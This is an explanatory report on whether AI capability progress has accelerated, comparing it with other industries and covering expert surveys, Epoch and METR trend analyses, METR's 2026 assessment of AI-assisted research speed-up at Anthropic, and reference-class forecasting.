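# Which other industries could show whether AI progress is accelerating

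## What is being asked, and why look at other industries?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can clearly do more than they could ten years ago, but people disagree about whether AI now improves faster than it used to or has followed a fairly steady trend that only recently became impressive. AI's record is short, and researchers have often changed what they measure, so people on both sides look at technologies with longer histories, such as computer chips, solar panels, aircraft and the web, to see how often their progress sped up and why. A technology used for this comparison is called a reference industry.

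### The exchange of 2016

Three bloggers put the question in roughly this form in the summer of 2016. Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, had recently published *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy run by computer emulations of human brains. His argument required the emulations to arrive before ordinary AI, the kind that programmers write or train. He held that progress in ordinary AI had been slow and had not been accelerating. He estimated on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that at past rates a typical subfield would need two to four centuries to reach human ability. He also doubted that more researchers would shorten the wait by much. He argued that twice as many researchers will probably write twice as many papers, but that in the cases where someone has measured research progress itself, it grows more like the square root of the number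 of researchers, so doubling them would produce about 1.4 times the progress.

J. Storrs Hall, a futurist and AI researcher, replied in *The coming AI phase change* (2016). He accepted the point about diminishing returns but argued that AI was also moving from universities into companies, which reward machines that work over ideas that look clever. Once AI visibly worked, he expected money and talent to pour in and produce faster results, which would attract more money, as had happened in aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. He also recalled a conversation from 2005, just after five driverless vehicles had completed a 131.2-mile race. The best entrant in the previous race, a year and a half earlier, had managed only 7.3 miles. A fellow researcher told him that the improvement was no real advance, since the teams had only recombined existing techniques. If that attitude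 was common, academics would tend to overlook the sort of progress Hall had in mind, and Hanson's evidence came largely from academics. Hall thought AI might be entering exponential growth, but he admitted that he did not know how to label the vertical axis of the graph.

Ten days later Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, called the claim that progress was not accelerating one of the weakest in Hanson's book, and looked for industries that had been through a change like the one Hall described. He saw only weak signs of a shift in photovoltaics, around 2007. Hypertext, the linked text that makes up the web, had spread explosively in the early 1990s, but the software had hardly become more powerful. He took this as weak evidence against accelerating progress towards human-level AI, and ended by asking readers which other industries he should look at.

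### What counts as speeding up

Suppose someone does manage to label Hall's axis, and the best system scores 10 in the first year. That score is the level. The improvement rate is the percentage the level rises in a year, and acceleration is a rise in the improvement rate. Two invented series show the difference between improvement and acceleration.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
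| Steady series: level | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Gain over the year before | | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Improvement rate | | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accelerating series: level | 10 | 20 | 60 | 240 |
| Gain over the year before | | 10 | 40 | 180 |
| Improvement rate | | 100% | 200% | 300% |

At an improvement rate r, written as a fraction, the level doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. The steady series keeps a doubling time of twelve months, while the accelerating series goes from twelve months to about seven and a half and then to six. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the steady series is a straight line and the accelerating one curves upwards.

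Most of the confusion comes from the steady series. Its yearly gains are 10, then 20, then 40, so someone looking at them may conclude that progress is speeding up, while the percentage gain stays the same. This report uses percentages because many technologies have improved by a roughly constant percentage for long stretches, and if all of them counted as accelerating, the word would no longer distinguish anything.

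How large a rise deserves attention is a separate question. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked about "rapid acceleration". It defined this as a more than threefold increase in the rate of AI progress, so that each year brings about as much progress as three years used to. The accelerating series in the table would not meet this definition, because its doubling time has halved, which makes it only twice as fast as at the start. Two people who agree on every number can therefore disagree about whether AI is accelerating, if one means any lasting rise and the other means a threefold one.

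### What Hanson's respondents answered

Hanson started his survey in 2012 at UAI, a conference on probabilistic methods in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over the previous twenty years his old field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where it began to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues at the conference with twenty years' experience roughly agreed. Until 2017, he kept asking the same question of experts he met at talks and workshops. He asked them to judge their field as people had conceived of it twenty years before, because anyone can pick out in hindsight the areas that happened to go well.

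The answers on distance varied widely. Thore Husfeldt put progress on explanations that humans can understand at under 0.5%, while Boi Faltings thought programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had already passed human ability twenty years earlier. Typical answers were between 5 and 10%, and dividing twenty years by those fractions gives Hanson's two to four centuries. His list has nine answers on pace.

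| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probabilistic methods | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | About 5% | Slower |
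| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, only in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, only in the last five years |

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, has published two summaries of these answers that appear to conflict. *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that only one respondent, in the slowest-moving subfield, observed acceleration, while *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the share at 44%. Hanson asked about fifteen people, and nine of them answered on pace. Four of the nine reported faster progress, which gives the 44%, while three reported the same pace and two reported slower progress. The other six gave no answer on pace or perhaps never heard that part of the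 question. "Only one" fits the list between May 2014 and July 2015, when Dollar was the only respondent reporting a speed-up. The table on the same page as the "only one" summary marks four respondents as positive, so that summary is most likely out of date.

For the finished list, 44% is the right figure, but it is on the high side because it counts the "few" UAI attendees as one respondent. If they were three people, the share drops to 4 in 11, or 36%. With so few respondents, the dates matter more than the total. Every report of an unchanged pace comes from 2012. Kelley, Kautz and Legault answered in 2015 and 2016, and all three reported a speed-up that had begun between 2011 and 2013. They worked in different subfields from the earlier respondents, so their answers are hardly proof that the pace changed, but by the time Hall and McCluskey were writing, Hanson's own list no longer gave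 much support to the claim that it hadn't.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts had already raised a more basic doubt in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015). She noted that Hanson gathered his answers in conversation and that they agreed with his own opinion. She also suggested that respondents might expect the fraction covered to grow exponentially and yet not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration. The answer "5%, no acceleration" would then be compatible with two very different forecasts. A field that is 5% of the way there would need about 86 more years if the distance covered doubled every twenty years, but 380 if it covered another 5% every twenty years.

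A larger survey in 2016 appeared to reverse the finding. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Of these, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10% said the first half. The questionnaire, which appears in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), asked in which half "the rate of progress in your area" had been higher, but did not define "rate". A researcher who had seen a steady doubling, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80, could truthfully choose the second half because the absolute gains were larger. The median career was also only six years long, so a typical respondent was comparing one three-year period with another. The survey establishes that most machine-learning researchers in 2016 felt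 progress was speeding up, but not whether the improvement rate was rising or constant.

Answers to the other half of the question varied greatly with experience. When AI Impacts projected each respondent's fraction forward, as Hanson had done, the answers of researchers with less than ten years in their field implied a median wait of 24 years from 2020. The median was 142 years for those with at least twenty years in their field, a group of only eight people. The survey data fit two explanations. Most of the progress may have been recent, which would lower the average pace that veterans had seen, or newcomers may have overestimated the progress they had witnessed.

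Later rounds of the survey have tracked researchers' expectations more than the pace of progress. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio on the fourth round, gives the year by which researchers see a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the answers from late 2024. AI had clearly surprised these researchers, most of all between 2022 and 2023, but a forecast can change either because progress sped up or because the forecasters had misjudged a steady trend. Small changes in wording also affect the answers. When the 2024 respondents were asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave a date 56 years later than the one for every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review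 of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that they over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Researchers' impressions are therefore a reason to investigate the pace of AI progress, but they are a poor way to measure it.

### Four things that can speed up

Even people who agree on a definition of acceleration have to specify what is accelerating. Capability is what the best available system can do. Price is the cost of a fixed amount of that capability. Inputs are the money, people and computing power used to make the next system. Adoption is how many people and firms use the technology, and how heavily. Each has its own rate of improvement, and any of these rates can rise while the others stay the same.

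The participants in the 2016 exchange were often talking about different items on this list. Hanson's survey concerned capability. Hall began with inputs and inferred that capability would follow. McCluskey's solar test relied on Swanson's law, which describes the falling price of solar modules, and his hypertext test was about adoption. McCluskey saw this problem himself. He thought AI had quite likely begun to affect people's lives at a faster rate, but found it much less clear that AI was approaching human intelligence any faster.

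Hall's argument depends mostly on the step from inputs to capability, for which there is some rough evidence. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers to imagine that the previous decade had seen only half as much research effort. The median answer was that AI would have made 30% less progress, close to the 29% implied by Hanson's square-root rule. The researchers attached more importance to computing. If its cost had fallen by a factor of 5 over the decade instead of the actual 20, the median respondent would have expected 50% less progress. These are guesses by some 60 or 70 people about a hypothetical past, but they suggest that adding staff and adding computing power should not be expected to have the same effect. They also suggest that, without a measurement of capability, a boom in investment is only weak evidence of a boom in capability.

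### What another industry can supply

Only measurements of AI can show that its progress has accelerated, but other industries can supply a base rate, meaning the share of past technologies whose improvement rate rose and stayed up. If five out of fifty comparable technologies had done so, a claim that AI has done so would need fairly strong evidence; if thirty had, it would need much less. The base rate depends heavily on which technologies are included in the comparison group, or reference class. Grace and colleagues remark that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been "impressively regular", which suggests a low base rate, but these three fields are well documented and may not be typical.

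A comparison can also show whether a proposed mechanism has worked before. Hall's mechanism was the move from universities to industry, so the relevant cases are technologies that made the same move. One of McCluskey's readers suggested personal computers instead. At Xerox PARC, Xerox's research laboratory, building special hardware had been worthwhile until mass-produced PCs arrived and custom machines could no longer keep up. McCluskey answered that this would be relevant if economies of scale were driving AI, but Hall's point was about researchers' incentives, and any shift of that kind in computing had happened long before. He had also found it hard to estimate how fast an industry was progressing while academics still led it, and without that estimate a speed-up can't be measured.

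Finally, other industries show that how fast a technology seems to improve can depend on what is measured. McCluskey read the hypertext case as a boom in adoption alone. Another commenter pointed out that early web pages could link text little better than Apple's HyperCard program already did, but that the links became far more valuable as more people published pages. Hypertext's software features barely improved in those years, but the amount a user could reach with it grew greatly.

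## Has AI progress sped up, and in what units?

The claim to test against other industries is roughly that the best AI systems began improving about twice as fast around 2024 and have kept up that pace, and that the pace at Anthropic may have doubled again since October 2025. How well each part holds up depends a good deal on how researchers measure capability.

### Measuring across many tests

Developers usually report a new model's results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. These scores make a poor long-term record. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get near-perfect scores on each benchmark, and that the harder one that replaces it has a different scale, so nobody can plot the two sets of scores as one continuous line.

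METR grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that last a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds in half its attempts.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, instead combines many benchmarks statistically in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch also builds smaller indices of this type for single subjects, and those use a formula from educational testing. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

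p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Since different models take overlapping sets of questions, a computer can estimate all of these numbers together, much as a league table can rank teams that never played each other. Two models fix the scale: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

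### The break of 2024

Epoch first looked for a speed-up in ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Of the 149 models scored, 17 set a new best score. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 points, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

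A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch also compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard criteria that penalise a model for each extra parameter. The bent line scored better on both. In 2,000 random resamplings of the data, it scored better on AIC 90% of the time and on BIC about 80% of the time.

The size and date of the speed-up are less certain than its existence. Epoch's 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch associates the speed-up with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps in text before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the end of the date interval.

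The method may explain part of the mismatch, because two lines that have to meet can follow a sudden jump in autumn scores only by bending earlier. But ordinary models also seem to have sped up before reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, the best score rose by only 1.4 points in the thirteen months between GPT-4 and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. Over the next eleven months, models without reasoning gained another 10 points. These endpoints are hand-picked and have wide margins of error, so they allow only a rough comparison. Still, they suggest that reasoning models account for only part of the change, and that the year after GPT-4 was unusually slow, which makes later progress look faster by comparison.

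### Eight curves and later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) returned to the question with a stricter method. It tested which curve, fitted only to the data available at an earlier date, would have best predicted the results of later models. The test covered four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

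They tried eight curves on each measure. Here y is the measure and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and slope |
| Line with optional break | One line, or two with a breakpoint | At most one change, at a date the data determine |
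| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The slope rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The slope keeps rising, at a speed set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The slope rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite at a finite date |

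The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and the exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

For each curve, the researchers started with a small set of early models, fitted the curve, and compared its predictions with everything released later. They repeated this process, adding one observation each time. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which drew straight lines between record-setting models so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like a burst of progress. To check whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few points, they dropped observations.

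On ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models performed best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line performed best.

This is better evidence than the first analysis, because a flexible curve gets no credit for fitting the data used to draw it. But no test on old data can remove the effect of hindsight. The people who chose the eight curves in 2026 knew that reasoning models had arrived and done well, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to include that split. Epoch also found that several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't clearly show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

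The WeirdML result has two possible explanations. The record contains only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to reveal a break, or the speed-up may be narrower than the other three measures suggest. Those three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, and developers have used it heavily. Epoch accepts that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to check.

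Its September 2026 analysis fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. On the date of o1-preview's release, the reasoning line is about 4.7 points above the other, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. AI therefore had both a one-off jump and a faster trend afterward, so measuring from just before the jump to just after it will overstate the lasting change in pace.

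The trend line for reasoning models has also been straight. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored half a point above the line, and no other model had beaten that score by mid-August, when the data end. So the index of public models gives good evidence of one speed-up, in 2024, but no good evidence of a second.

### Longer tasks, and where the measurement stops

METR's time horizons also point to a speed-up, but the estimate of its size changed after METR revised its tasks. Epoch's first analysis, which used the original tasks, found that the trend steepened by 40% in October 2024. METR later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the update, reports that horizons on the revised set grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is about 3.3 doublings a year, up from 1.6, so the pace roughly doubled.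 Some of the difference between 40% and roughly 100% probably comes from the choice of tasks, though the two analyses also use different dates and models.

These measurements become much less precise as models' time horizons approach the length of the longest tasks. In the data Epoch used, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from under two hours to more than twenty. METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in spring 2026, was at least 16 hours. The time horizon became too imprecise to settle whether there had been a second speed-up just as that argument began.

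The main alternative to exponential growth is an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. A quantity y with a ceiling K then has a relative growth rate of r(1 − y/K). While y is small, this is almost exactly r, so the early part of the curve looks exponential. The rate falls to half of r when y reaches half the ceiling, and to zero at the ceiling. A good exponential fit to past data therefore doesn't prove that growth will stay exponential.

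Someone could easily have seen a slowdown in the data up to late 2025. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 162 minutes on 19 November. Those two points imply a doubling time of nearly nine months, longer than METR's original estimate of seven. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later, and using it as the endpoint instead reduces the doubling time to a little over four months.

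If an S-curve had already passed its midpoint by then, its ceiling would be at most twice the level reached, or about ten hours. METR later measured at least 16 hours, which is hard to reconcile with that ceiling. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling is still possible, and current data can't distinguish it from an exponential.

Growth could also slow without reaching a ceiling. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of spending on computing power. Developers can multiply a small budget quickly, but once it is a large share of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. If that is right, the speed-up since 2024 was real but came from a shift in spending that can happen only once.

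### A second speed-up at Anthropic?

The evidence for a second speed-up comes mainly from inside Anthropic. The company let METR staff examine its internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

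METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes the report at length, says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

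The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to having data on models Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three such models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. thezvi concedes that, without the unreleased models, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

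METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its analysis choices, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for that difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Anthropic may also have been catching up, judging by Epoch's public scores. At the end of September 2025, its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was three points behind GPT-5. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was nearly a point ahead of every other model in the table. Anthropic's best score rose at about 22 points a year between those two releases, compared with 13 points a year over the previous nineteen months, a ratio of 1.7. This rough calculation from public data is close to METR's estimate, so the speed-up at Anthropic is probably not just a product of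 the company's own index. But a company that moves from behind the leader to the front must improve faster than the leader for a time, so this is weak evidence about whether AI as a whole has sped up.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is closer to a guess than a measurement, and it doesn't show whether AI's help in research could sustain a speed-up. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff answered quickly, and because finishing some tasks faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

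Mythos could be explained by its size rather than by faster research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests the model was about five times larger. Building an unusually large model brings some future progress forward, but a developer can't keep scaling up that quickly. Todd thought this more plausible than a feedback loop in which AI was already making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast, although he wrote before METR's assessment.

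Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

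Anthropic had earlier made a more modest claim in public. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this statement with METR's calculation, from the private version of the same report, that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so nobody could measure whether the speedup had reached 2, though a good deal depended on it.

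According to Infobae, METR says its own figure might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Overall, a speed-up at Anthropic is likely, but the evidence for a second speed-up across the whole field is much weaker.

### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

Statements such as "1.9 times as fast" assume that a point gained in 2026 is as much progress as a point gained in 2024. Time horizons raise the same problem. If the longest task a model can do goes from one hour to two, four and eight in successive years, progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady on a logarithmic scale.

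A convention can settle which word to use here, but the size of an acceleration still depends on how growth is measured. When growth goes from threefold to tenfold a year, the yearly gain rises 4.5 times, from 200% to 900%, while the number of doublings per year only about doubles, from 1.6 to 3.3. Counting doublings is more useful for comparing growth rates across technologies because it better fits the idea of making two years' progress in one.

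Hours at least have a meaning outside AI, but going from one minute to two may not be the same amount of improvement as going from eight hours to sixteen. A long task is often a series of short ones, so the second step might be easier for a model that has learned to notice and correct its own mistakes. Todd mentions such general skills as a possible cause of faster-than-exponential growth on these tests. The horizon could then rise sharply while the underlying skill improved steadily.

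Index points have meaning only within the formula given earlier, where the odds that a model answers a question correctly, p/(1 − p), are e^(a(θ − b)). Equal steps on the scale mean only that each extra point of ability multiplies the odds on a given question by the same factor. If we replace the ability score with φ = e^θ and the difficulty with β = e^b, the odds become (φ/β)^a and every prediction stays the same, so no test result could favour one scale over the other. Yet a model series that climbs in a straight line on the first scale grows exponentially on the second. The index is an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, only because its designers chose a formula that makes it one.

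Benchmark design can also distort measures of progress. A test that every current model passes, or every one fails, can't distinguish between them, so designers choose questions that separate the models of the day. Developers then train their next models with those tests in mind. An index made from such tests may show large gains between generations partly because the questions were well placed to detect them. If newer tests do this better than older ones, the index will appear to accelerate. Two indices that rely on similar tests would share this error. ECI, Epoch's mathematics index and Anthropic's AECI all have this weakness, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. METR's horizons avoid some of the problem because their scale is based on how long people take to do the tasks, but they too concentrate on programming.

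The best reply to these objections is that some conclusions hold under any smooth change of scale. Let y be the old score and g(y) a new one that rises smoothly with it. The new score changes at the rate g′(y) × dy/dt. Because y is the same just before and just after a trend break, g′(y) is also the same and cancels when one slope is divided by the other. So if a score starts to climb 1.85 times as fast on one scale, it does so on every such scale, at least at the moment of the break. A gradual acceleration, however, can be turned into a straight line by choosing the right scale. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI's record contains a break or a gradual curve. Epoch's data lean towards a break but don't rule out a curve.

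Comparisons over the same stretch of the scale are also safe. OpenAI's best score rose from 150.0 to 161.7 in 259 days, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's rose from 150.0 to 162.5 in 197 days, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic started from almost the same score, got slightly further and took less time, and stretching or squeezing the scale between those levels wouldn't change that. But these comparisons can't show that the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 130 to 140, and a claim about acceleration over several years depends on that.

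WeirdML is also evidence against the idea that the method creates the acceleration. Epoch built that index in nearly the same way as its mathematics index, but a straight line fit the WeirdML data best, so the method doesn't automatically produce a speed-up. The short record limits how much one can conclude from this.

### The price of a fixed performance

Other industries have mostly avoided arguments about points by measuring something physical or something in dollars. Makers of solar panels can quote the cost of a watt of capacity, and DNA laboratories the cost of reading a genome. The closest equivalent in AI is the cost, each year, of running the cheapest system that reaches a fixed score. This resembles the quality-adjusted prices that economists calculate for computer chips. Its great advantage is that nobody needs to know how much better one model is than another. They only need to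 know that two models are about equally good, and changing the scale doesn't affect that judgement.

A price series still depends on the level of performance chosen. The sizes of published models roughly illustrate this, because the computing needed to run an ordinary model rises approximately with its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and scored 114.6 on Epoch's extended index in April 2022. Two years later, Meta's Llama 3 scored slightly higher with 8 billion, a reduction in size of about eightfold a year. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 127.7 in July 2024, and less than eight months later Google's Gemma 3 scored higher with 27 billion, a reduction of about seventyfold a year.

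The two figures differ by a factor of nearly nine, but this doesn't establish that the decline sped up by that much. The scores have wide margins of error, a single pair of models can be unrepresentative, and parameter count is only a proxy for price. The price also includes the developer's profit margin, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, which raises the cost of each task even when the cost per word falls. Careful researchers who chose different tests, performance levels or starting dates could easily publish rates of decline that differ several-fold.

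A price series also doesn't measure how quickly the best models reach new levels of capability, which is what most people mean when they ask whether AI is accelerating. A task has no price until some system can do it. Mythos raised the best score but cost about five times as much to use. A capability index records that as rapid progress, but a price series doesn't record it at first.

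## What makes an industry a fair comparison?

AI is software, a product of fast-growing spending on computing power, a field that has moved from universities into companies, and perhaps a technology that nearly every firm will use. Each description puts AI in a different group of past technologies, and each group has its own base rate of acceleration. Suppose 2 of 20 kinds of software had sped up and stayed faster, compared with 10 of 20 technologies that went through an investment boom. AI belongs to both groups, so its base rate could be 10% or 50%.

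Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the class doesn't solve it, because narrower classes have fewer members. "Software that went through an investment boom" describes AI better than either group alone, but it may have only three members, and the class that matches AI in every respect contains only AI. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, and not just the frequency definition, as many philosophers had thought. In his view, a probability always holds relative to some class, so there is no single true base rate to discover. A forecaster still has to decide which class to rely on.

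### Forecasting from past cases

Psychologists developed a practical way of using such classes in the 1970s. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, noticed that people who forecast the sales of a novel think about its plot and author, and give too little weight to how novels usually sell. Planners make the same mistake when they work through the steps of a project and ignore how long similar projects took. Kahneman and Tversky recommended choosing a reference class, finding its range of outcomes, making an intuitive guess, judging how reliable such guesses are, and then moving the guess towards the class average:

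forecast = m + k(g − m)

The forecast is m + k(g − m), where m is the class average, g is the guess, and k runs from 0 for worthless guesses to 1 for perfect ones. If novels sell 5,000 copies on average, an editor expects a particular novel to sell 25,000, and k is 0.3, then the forecast for that novel is 11,000 copies.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one member asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

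Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure for the British government in 2004. Bridges and tunnels had cost 33.8% more than forecast on average, and the procedure used such past overruns to raise new budgets, so nobody had to predict what would go wrong. For a bridge with an estimated cost of £100 million, it added £23 million if the government would accept an even chance of overspending, and £55 million if it would accept only a one-in-five chance.

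*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021) found that British projects using the method beat their target for staying within budget by 12%, while American projects fell short by 17%. This is encouraging, but the two countries differ in other ways, and a bigger budget is easier to keep to.

The method suits bridges because engineers have finished many of them, each has a forecast and a final cost, and their overruns have similar causes. Flyvbjerg warned that the right reference class is harder to find for new technologies, and that past cases may fail to predict an unprecedented outcome. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no relevant reference class.

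They also suggested a partial remedy, which is to compare a different quantity. Development projects in different fields can be compared by their percentage overruns, even when comparing their costs isn't useful. Similarly, watts of solar capacity and sequenced genomes measure different things, but we can compare how much faster each technology improved after some date than before it. This lets us group technologies into a class, though it will be smaller and more varied than a class of bridges.

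People can also decide too quickly that AI resembles nothing else. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) describes a "uniqueness bias" among planners, who see their projects as more unusual than they are, partly because they assume that what is new locally is new everywhere.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Psychologists call forecasting from similar cases the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case itself the inside view. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Robin Hanson applied the outside view to the whole of history. He counted four shifts to much faster growth, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. By his figures, brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every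 15 years. Each rate is between 57 and 270 times the one before. Another speedup in that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months, and Hanson himself estimated a week to a month. He told readers to expect excuses for why the next transition would be an exception.

The class supplies only three such ratios, and they compare brain size with population and population with economic output. Hanson has also used a quite different class for AI itself. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that most innovation consists of many small improvements, so AI is unlikely to arrive suddenly. The two forecasts can both be right, since one concerns the economy and the other a technology, but they give very different impressions of what history suggests.

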